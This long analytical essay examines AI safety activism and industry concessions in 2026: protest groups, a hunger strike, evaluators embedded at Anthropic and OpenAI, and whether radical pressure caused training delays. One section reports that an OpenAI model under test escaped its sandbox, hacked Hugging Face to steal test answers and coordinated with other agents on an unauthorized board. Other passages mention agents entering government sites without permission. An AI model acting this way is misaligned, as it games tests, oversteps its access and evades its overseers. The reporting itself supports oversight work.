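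Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same headquarters. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), the demands include that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), stop training AI, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Callender's leverage is bad publicity. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying that a strike of more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic," and names OpenAI as a possible next target. The strike reached its tenth day on December 2. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates consider the danger and how open they are to drastic measures.

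PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants the halt to be temporary and mostly holds small, lawful protests. ControlAI runs advertising campaigns instead of protests and has persuaded British legislators to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. MIRI wants an international ban on superintelligence. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute is best known for its open letters.

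The Center for AI Safety organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Sam Altman signed. Encode, which began as a youth organization, works on specific bills, including California's SB 53.

No prominent AI safety group combines radical tactics with a modest demand. The Rainforest Action Network and Martin Luther King Jr. both did, so they could negotiate with their targets themselves. Stop AI can hardly do so, because a frontier AI company cannot meet its demand to halt work and stay in business. A company under pressure from Stop AI would therefore have to look for someone else to negotiate with.

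Callender comes closest to filling the gap. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender named eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike, and that Anthropic could meet at least one on its own. The article's headline mentions a warning that "AI might kill everyone." Issuing a warning like that would not give rivals a technical lead, though it might displease the company's new shareholders.

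### Threats, an attack and the condemnations that followed

Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over tactics. According to PauseAI, its leaders refused to allow illegal direct action by Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who went on to found Stop AI. Stop AI has since treated much of the AI safety movement as an enemy. In February 2025 one of its protesters took the stage at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and funds much of the work on AI safety. The protester called one speaker, who chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a murderer. Stop AI has also criticized Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the race to build superintelligence as much as it does.

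In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of threats from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had alerted the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI's American branch said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, but PauseAI had organized a protest the year before with the man Stop AI accused. In April 2026 police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

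Moderates have also cut ties with their own staff. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to direct its public engagement, then quickly parted with him after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk from AI.

Stop AI's warning to the companies is better evidence of its opposition to violence than any statement, because it meant reporting one of its own senior members. Still, no organization in the movement can control a lone attacker. That may be less damaging than it sounds, because by Kydd and Walter's reasoning an attack hurts trust most when people believe the moderates could have prevented it, and few people who know these groups would believe that of PauseAI. But voters who have only heard of PauseAI, Stop AI and another protest group called Stop the AI Race may assume they are all the same organization, much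 as donors in 1966 confused King's organization with the advocates of Black Power.

### What the embedded evaluators agreed to

Companies have long dealt openly with evaluators. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

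However, the companies kept control of what evaluators could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not ask for any redactions.

In September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

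Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR such access, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risk assessments | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them |
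| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models could secretly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model saved during training, along with monitoring records | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays |
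| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models | Finding and fixing problems during training | It will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

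EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms of this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026), Apollo can use what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage the kind of employee who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack from contacting Apollo.

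Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

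The assessors won some useful protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work essential. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On the scale for concessions, these protections move the arrangement from mere access toward a verifiable practice, although either company could still end its program.

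METR's first reports from inside Anthropic, published on November 5, show the value and limits of these terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could reveal how much was missing, and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but outsiders still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

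The assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research also increased pressure on the industry. According to NPR, it raised concern about recursive self-improvement, which some people in the field want new regulation to prevent. A company that gives an honest evaluator access has to accept that the evaluator's findings may help the protesters.

Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise, but they don't represent protesters. When Callender stopped eating, METR's staff already had access to Anthropic's internal tools and had published their first findings. They had no authority to call off the hunger strike, and Callender had never asked them to negotiate. A campaign group such as PauseAI could promise to stop protesting about a particular practice once METR confirmed that Anthropic had changed it. Anthropic would then have a reason to let METR check, and PauseAI's members would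 not have to rely on the company's word.

### How the leading candidates compare

The ratings below are judgments, based on the public record, of how well each organization meets the four requirements for a moderate partner. They may become outdated because a group's access can change quickly.

| Candidate | Access to the target | Grantable demand | Reduces pressure or lends legitimacy | Standing with its own side |
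|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Weak at companies, better with British legislators | A pause, no; safety reports on time, yes | Can end its own small protests | Good with members, poor with Stop AI |
| ControlAI | Good with British legislators | Its ban on superintelligence needs governments | Can bring political support | Independent of the largest safety funder, which it criticizes |
| Center for AI Safety | Mixed, and worse at Anthropic since it organized a public statement against the company | Depends on the campaign | Can gather prominent signatures | Broad, but not a membership group |
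| Encode | Good with state legislators, poor at OpenAI | Yes, specific bills | Can tell legislators whether a bill is strong enough | Good with moderates |
| METR and Apollo | Very good at companies | Yes, access and publication | Can vouch for a company's safety work | Respected for expertise, suspected of closeness to industry |
| Government testing institutes | Good at companies | Yes, early access to models | Can lend official approval | They belong to the state, not the movement |

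None of these organizations meets all four requirements. How well the government institutes in the last row fit also depends on the target. An AI company can make an agreement with a government institute, but a government would be bargaining with itself. Government testing is also not always strong. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticized it in spring 2026, when the US testing center was reportedly about to get a new director.

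Most recent protests have hurt companies mainly through publicity. This favors METR and Apollo as partners, because their approval may reassure journalists and legislators. If thousands of people began blocking data centers, a company would instead need a partner with followers.

Encode looks like a stronger partner for a government than the evaluators do, because it can negotiate the wording of a law and then tell other legislators whether the result deserves support. It could not promise that Stop AI would end its protests, but legislators who only want political cover for a vote may not need that promise.

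### Friends in the industry, enemies in the White House

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

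Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticizes the whole movement for its ties to the industry. Activists who see METR as part of that movement may not accept its evaluations.

Defenders of the arrangement can point to some safeguards. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. The social ties are also hard to avoid, since few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them have worked or studied together. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess.

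METR's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but not a hard test, because METR still agreed that the overall risk was low. A finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be stronger evidence. There is no good answer to Gyges's point about revocable authority as long as the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A law guaranteeing those things would address the objection better than anything METR could do.

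The White House may distrust a group that companies trust. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, many commentators on the tech right attacked AI safety groups as doomers, leftists or agents of effective altruism. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism." In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR, and found that all nine spiked after the resignation.

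Johnston argues that the backlash came largely from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He chose accounts that were already spreading these messages, so his data don't show how many Americans agreed with them, and he acknowledges that some prominent critics had no known industry ties. He also runs a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. Even if he is right about who drove the backlash, an official who fears being called a friend of effective altruists will still avoid meeting METR.

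So far the hostility has not shut evaluators out. METR took part in a congressional briefing on loss of control in mid-September, and the White House Accord committed companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Trump could support that clause without endorsing any particular evaluator. Moderates who have trouble at the White House may do better to ask for a safeguard such as independent testing and let a company choose from several qualified groups, provided that the qualifications are strict enough to exclude evaluators that would defer to the company.

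### Leicht's case against building a movement

Some moderates would rather have no popular movement behind them. Leicht argued for this position in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in early September 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

Leicht argues that useful AI policy changes as the technology does, so a movement that had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would by now have an unworkable demand. Supporters may see any change of demand as a betrayal. They also lack a visible measure of success like the death counts that let road safety campaigners move from seatbelts to speed limits. Leicht therefore expects activists with broader grievances, over jobs, inequality or the environment, to take over the movement.

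He also thinks building a movement would damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed voters really opposed it. Leicht argues that if safety funders had been organizing that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial.

Last, he accepts that a radical flank can help moderates if outsiders see the two as clearly separate, but he doubts that AI safety groups could achieve that separation when the same funders may support both the protesters and the policy experts. He prefers narrow organizations for particular constituencies, and offers Encode as a model.

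Events since then support part of this. Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and unions, launched in August 2026 and held a walkout in 50 cities on October 20 to call for a pause in AI development. Some of the roughly two dozen people outside OpenAI's office carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers," according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Leicht predicted this mixture of causes. But the movement's founders came from outside the AI safety world, which makes it harder to call artificial.

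His argument about changing demands is weaker if different groups do different jobs. Protesters can keep asking for a pause while Encode rewrites its bills and METR updates its tests. The civil rights movement worked somewhat like this, with activists marching while NAACP lobbyists negotiated clauses in Washington. A narrow focus does not guarantee good relations with AI companies. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode.

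Leicht was also deciding whether to create a movement, but by late 2026 one existed regardless of what funders wanted. Johnston cites polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the previous year. Leicht's advice can still help moderates now that the protest movement exists. They can keep their budgets, staff and spokespeople separate from the protesters' and disclose their funding sources before an opponent does.

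### Anthropic as a partner to government

Callender wants Anthropic to stop training AI and to spend most of its money lobbying for a treaty, which treats the company as both a target and a possible advocate. Anthropic has some of what a government wants from a moderate partner. Amodei can get a meeting with the president, and when a leading developer supports a rule, opponents find it harder to argue that the rule would destroy the industry. In its draft bill, Anthropic also asked for something Congress could plausibly grant.

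But Anthropic's access is unreliable, as the Pentagon showed when it designated the company a supply chain risk. More importantly, Anthropic cannot speak for the activists protesting outside its offices. A deal between Anthropic and Congress would not ease the protests unless the protesters liked the terms, and many would assume that the company had written the rules to suit itself.

Anthropic therefore fits better as what political opportunity research calls an influential ally, which can help moderates gain access to policymakers but has its own aims. Legislators could consult Anthropic on what is technically feasible but still ask Encode or PauseAI whether the bill is worth having.

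## The AI safety concessions of autumn 2026 and what caused them

Between July and December 2026, leading AI companies went from asking for tools that might one day slow AI down to delaying some of their own models. Radical demands became more prominent over the same months, so this is the best opportunity so far to look for a radical flank effect in AI. But any such effect is hard to isolate, because an alarming accident, an election and the largest stock market listing in history happened in the same period.

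| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 10 | Amodei calls for binding tests of AI models |
| July 16–21 | Hugging Face discloses an attack, and OpenAI admits that its models carried it out |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August 18 | OpenAI confirms that it has paused some training |
| Early September | Senator Sanders pushes for a pause and a ban on superintelligence |
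| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his pacing plan, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse it |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra; six executives sign the White House Accord |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces METR's employee-like access |
| November 3 | Democrats win the midterm elections |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |
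| November 18–19 | Critics publish a statement against Anthropic, which goes public the next day |
| November 23 | Elliot Callender begins a hunger strike outside Anthropic |
| November 30 | Amodei announces a training delay and proposes a law |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models. On July 16 it disclosed that AI agents had broken into some of its systems, though it did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

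Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its guardrails turned off. Instead of solving the test, the model broke out of its closed environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Hugging Face's chief executive did not think OpenAI had meant any harm. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

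Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked OpenAI's August pause directly to the model's escape. The pause came before Coxon's resignation and Sanders's September push, so neither could have caused it.

### Who was behind *Pacing the Frontier*

Amodei took the word "pacing" from the July statement and linked to its website in his September essay. The site credits the text collectively to the employees who signed it. They include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the day the statement came out that Anthropic and OpenAI had also officially endorsed it.

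The milder alternative to a pause came from inside the industry, six weeks before Coxon resigned. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI described the world as locked in a deadly race in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Within a month, OpenAI had paused part of its training on its own.

### The plan of September 12

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that self-improving AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

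He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier AI company gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

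Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He said models at the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, give researchers plenty to study. If that is his real reason, he changed his position because the models became more capable.

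According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. None of the three named a date or a limit. Altman's reply was less of a change than it seemed. The day before, Siddiqui (2026) had reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

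OpenAI acted on its statements, though again after failures of its own. It disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission, and it paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar."

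### "Not a safe AI company"

The harshest public criticism of Anthropic came on November 18, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the center as joining a coalition. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), later said that the center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

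The signers do not form a radical flank in the usual sense. They include Nate Soares, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, but Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Two others, Igor Babuschkin and Thomas Wolf, helped found xAI and Hugging Face respectively. The signers agreed that Anthropic did not deserve its reputation, but they could hardly have agreed on what it should do, and their statement contains no specific demand that Anthropic could have granted.

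Nor did it stop investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

### Amodei's second essay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

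*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a federal law. Amodei's June 10 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that the government should regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates airplanes. Comparing the two essays helps to separate what he wanted before the attack on Hugging Face from what he added later. Parekh (2026) summarizes the November version in *AI*.

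| Subject | June | November |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Support for state laws requiring companies to disclose safety procedures | Required whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use |
| Testing | Mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research | Mandatory tests by government or licensed third parties |
| Power to block | Release of a model | Release and internal training |
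| Embedded evaluators | Not proposed | Required |
| AI that improves AI | Covered by the tests | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days as well |
| Pace | Stricter rules possible later | Limits on training or release without matching gains in safety |

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), they proposed shared safety standards, as well as limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time.

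### How much the companies granted

On the scale for concessions, from statements to binding rules, most of this ranks low:

| Grade | Concessions since July |
|---|---|
| Statement | The endorsements of September 12, and the legal proposals of November 30 |
| Access | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Revocable promise | The White House Accord, and Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Verifiable practice | METR's published findings, and models that the companies held back from release |
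| Binding rule | No federal law; California's new laws on AI evaluators and auditors |

Anthropic's delay in pretraining falls between a promise and a verifiable practice. The public cannot see whether a company has started a training run, but METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in February because it feared falling behind. Nine months later, it accepted some of that disadvantage without requiring any rival to delay too.

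The 14-day wait is much smaller. Suppose that research goes *s* times faster with the new model than with the old one, and that researchers carry on with the old model during a wait of *w* days. The wait then delays the next model by

*w*(1 − 1/*s*)

days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs 7 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would cost 30 to 45. However fast self-improvement becomes, a wait of 14 days can never delay the next model by more than 14 days. Amodei says that it may grow longer, but according to Parekh he describes all these voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

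The movement's most radical demands remain unmet. No frontier AI company has agreed to stop training more capable models, to end work on self-improving AI or to accept a ban on superintelligence, and no government has signed a treaty requiring any of these steps. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

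### Critics who want someone else to decide

Some critics object less to the proposed pace than to who would set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefited Anthropic, which could revise the plan whenever it got in the way. For instance, Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so a law requiring such tests would burden its rivals more. Karpf also thinks Amodei put business ahead of his concern, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

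Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators without that backing will either take much better-paid jobs at the companies they judge or be outmatched by those companies' staff. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

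The November essay answers part of this, because Amodei now wants evaluators to have legal backing and regulators to have the power to stop a training run. A waiting period could also let rivals catch up with whichever company was ahead, so it is hard to explain as a plan to protect the leader. But Karpf's main objection, that a company is proposing the terms of its own regulation, still stands. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Neither proposal requires a halt, so a legislator could accept the critics' argument about who should decide without accepting the radicals' argument about how much AI to build.

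### Did radical pressure cause the changes?

The timing allows for a radical flank effect in September but not in August. Amodei published his plan four days after Coxon called for considering a temporary ban, and shortly after Sanders called for a pause. The November delay is harder to attribute. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining that month, so it may have decided on the delay before Callender's hunger strike began on November 23. It had also been moving staff to safety work for months.

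The companies' leaders do not credit radicals for the concessions. In September, Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack and self-improving AI as reasons, and in November he stressed that no new incident had prompted the delay. His silence about protesters is weak evidence that they had no influence, because an executive who admitted giving way to them would invite more protests. But nobody has produced evidence comparable to the recording in which Robert Kennedy warned that Black Americans might turn to more radical leaders. Siddiqui wrote that Altman's new caution followed researchers' warnings, resignations and security disclosures, but that describes the order of events rather than Altman's reasons.

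Moderates received most of what the companies gave. METR and Apollo Research got better access, and the employees who had asked for pacing saw their bosses adopt the idea. Stop AI and PauseAI got nothing they had asked for. A positive radical flank effect would produce this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if the companies found the moderates' requests more sensible. The delays in training differ from a settlement with moderates, because nobody negotiated them and no group promised anything in return.

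Anthropic and OpenAI have probably faced the most protest, and they have made the largest concessions. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced comparable training delays by early December, although Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slower pace. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement on November 29 for a leap in its Gemini models. Factors other than protest may explain the difference between these companies. OpenAI had the worst accident, and Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts both critics who hold it to its promises and employees who want it to be careful. Activists also tend to target companies that already seem receptive, so the correlation could exist even if protest had no effect.

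Change had begun before the autumn. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei already wanted mandatory tests and government power to block a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order to go further. The radicals of the autumn cannot take credit for any of that. The later additions still need explaining: embedded evaluators, control over internal training, the waiting period and the limits on pace. In June Amodei had written that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon," but that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

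Anthropic's position did not move steadily in one direction, either. Its October draft bill was weaker than the June essay in at least one respect. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to authorize and inspect outside evaluators, but the draft did not require them to have a license. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling," and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This is the clearest sign that outside criticism changed what Anthropic asked for. But the critics were mostly moderates comparing the wording of two bills, and the Democrats had won the midterms in the meantime.

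### Other causes

Amodei's two reasons explain much of what happened. The Hugging Face attack accounts for OpenAI's August pause better than any protest does, and further failures came just before its September pause. Faster self-improvement could explain why Amodei went beyond his June proposals, especially since Anthropic said that autumn that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross the company's own warning threshold. Neither reason explains why the leaders of four rival companies publicly took the same position within nine hours, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack.

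Fear of a harsher law might explain the concessions. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms," and named Sanders's proposal as the more extreme alternative. A radical flank effect is most plausible here, because a radical demand would have made a milder one attractive to the companies. But a Republican Congress was not going to pass a pause. Executives may have feared what a later Congress would do, or a lesser crackdown such as mandatory licensing, but in that case much of the pressure came from ordinary politics.

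Elections made that fear more realistic. September 12 was 52 days before the midterms, and legislators had begun to see that voters might reward them for restraining AI companies. By November 30 the Democrats had won, and Amodei had good reason to propose a bill before the new majority wrote its own. Radicals could also have had influence through the election, if people like Coxon had made voters worried. But many voters were angry about data centers and lost jobs, which have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

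The evidence that commercial interest caused the concessions is mixed. A reputation for caution helps Anthropic win customers and staff, and its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan, so pausing some training may have cost it less than usual. But both companies held back products they could have sold, and OpenAI gave up a stock market listing in 2026.

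Amodei offers a different commercial explanation, that companies copy one another's good practices to attract employees. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI reached agreements with outside assessors a month after Anthropic did so with METR, which fits this account but also fits the simpler explanation that Altman was keeping a promise he had made in September.

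### California's two bills

California offers a useful comparison because its legislature passed two AI safety bills within about a year, one stricter and one milder, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, the stricter one, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued developers that failed to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

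Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. The bill kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, along with protection for whistleblowers, but left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Anthropic supported it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Wiener won with SB 53 by asking for less than he had in SB 1047. This suggests that some activists were wrong to conclude from the veto that companies would fight even a moderate bill and that the movement therefore had to demand more. Newsom had just shown that he would veto the stricter bill, so companies had little reason to fear its return, which weakens the argument that SB 1047 acted as the radical demand and made SB 53 look reasonable. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 was easier to concede. PauseAI and other groups were calling for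 a halt in both years, and there is no sign that they frightened Newsom more in 2025.

The comparison also counts against the idea that stronger radical pressure brings firmer concessions. California enacted a binding law in 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation or the hunger strike outside Anthropic. A year later, when alarm about AI was far greater, the federal government produced only a voluntary accord. Newsom could sign a bill into law, but the supporters of federal regulation in September 2026 controlled neither the Senate floor nor the White House.
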